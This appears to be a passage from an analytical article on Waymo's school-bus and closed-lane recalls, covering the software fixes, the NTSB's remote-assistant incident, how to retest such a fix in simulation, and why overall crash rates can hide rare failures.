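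The violations continued after the fix, which Waymo installed in steps between 5 and 17 November 2025. The recall report says this followed "successful validation" but doesn't describe what that involved. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin's 20th citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

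The district had proposed that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), a district police official said that Waymo refused at a meeting in November and initially denied that its cars endangered students. In December the company collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise them. Waymo would have lost some business by pausing during those hours, but the pause would have removed most of the risk while the company found out whether the fix worked.

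At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The self-driving car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a prompt to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

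The assistant was part of the control loop, so a simulation in which the assistant always answers correctly would have missed this failure. A fair test would include some wrong and late answers, and check whether the car follows them over its own sensors.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus fix was adequate, because most of the incidents its investigation had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. The timing is good evidence that the wider problem continued, but less clear evidence that the fix failed to correct the fault it was written for, because the fleet had grown, people were watching it more closely, and some violations may have had other causes, as in the January case. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

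### Retesting a fix

Waymo's recall reports on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones don't mention simulation, so the public record doesn't show whether Waymo had simulated these situations before the incidents or used simulation to test the fixes. The published accounts of the November recalls don't show this either. Waymo's total of 10 billion simulated miles doesn't show how many simulated cars encountered a flooded road or a row of cones.

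The difference matters for the repair. If the simulator had no closed lanes, the team should add some. If it had them and the cars passed, something about the simulated lanes was wrong, and the same simulator may pass a fix that doesn't work. A sensible way to retest is:

1. Rebuild the recorded incident in simulation and run the old software. It should fail as it did on the road.
2. If the old software passes, correct the simulator before testing the fix.
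3. Run the new software on the incident and on variations that its developers haven't seen.
4. Repeat scenarios that the old software passed, in case the fix has broken something else.
5. Test the new software physically, together with any remote assistants it relies on.
6. Release it to a few vehicles, and count encounters as well as failures.

If the old version also passes the test, a pass by the new one is no evidence that the fix works. Teams are still most likely to skip the first step, testing the old version, because running software they already know is faulty seems pointless.

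The last step can take a long time. Suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 50 stopped school buses, and its developers claim to have cut that to at most one in 500. To support the claim at 95% confidence, they would need about 1,500 encounters with stopped buses without a violation. A large fleet may meet that many fairly quickly, but a few test cars won't meet that many in a week.

### What the crash rates leave out

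Waymo's published crash rates are better than its recalls might suggest. In December 2025 the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Rivers reports that Waymo has more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* cites company data covering 170 million driverless miles.

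These are Waymo's own figures, but outsiders have also examined its safety. NPR reports that analyses by the news website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. A newspaper analysis of federal data, described in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, which is an improvement on its own past but doesn't show how it compares with human drivers. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company had put more cars on the road.

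A vehicle can have a good crash rate and still have serious faults in rare conditions. If a robotaxi drove one mile in 100,000 near a closed freeway lane, and crashed there a thousand times as often per mile as it did elsewhere, those crashes would raise its overall rate by only 1%. The company could truthfully advertise that overall rate even if road workers had good reason to want its cars off the freeway.

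Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents this autumn. Several of them happened on the same day, so they may not be independent. Even if they were, 11 entries without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 24% for such entries. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi can reasonably go by the overall crash rate. But to decide whether the cars may return to the freeways, the California DMV needs to know how many closed lanes they have encountered since the latest fix and how many they entered.
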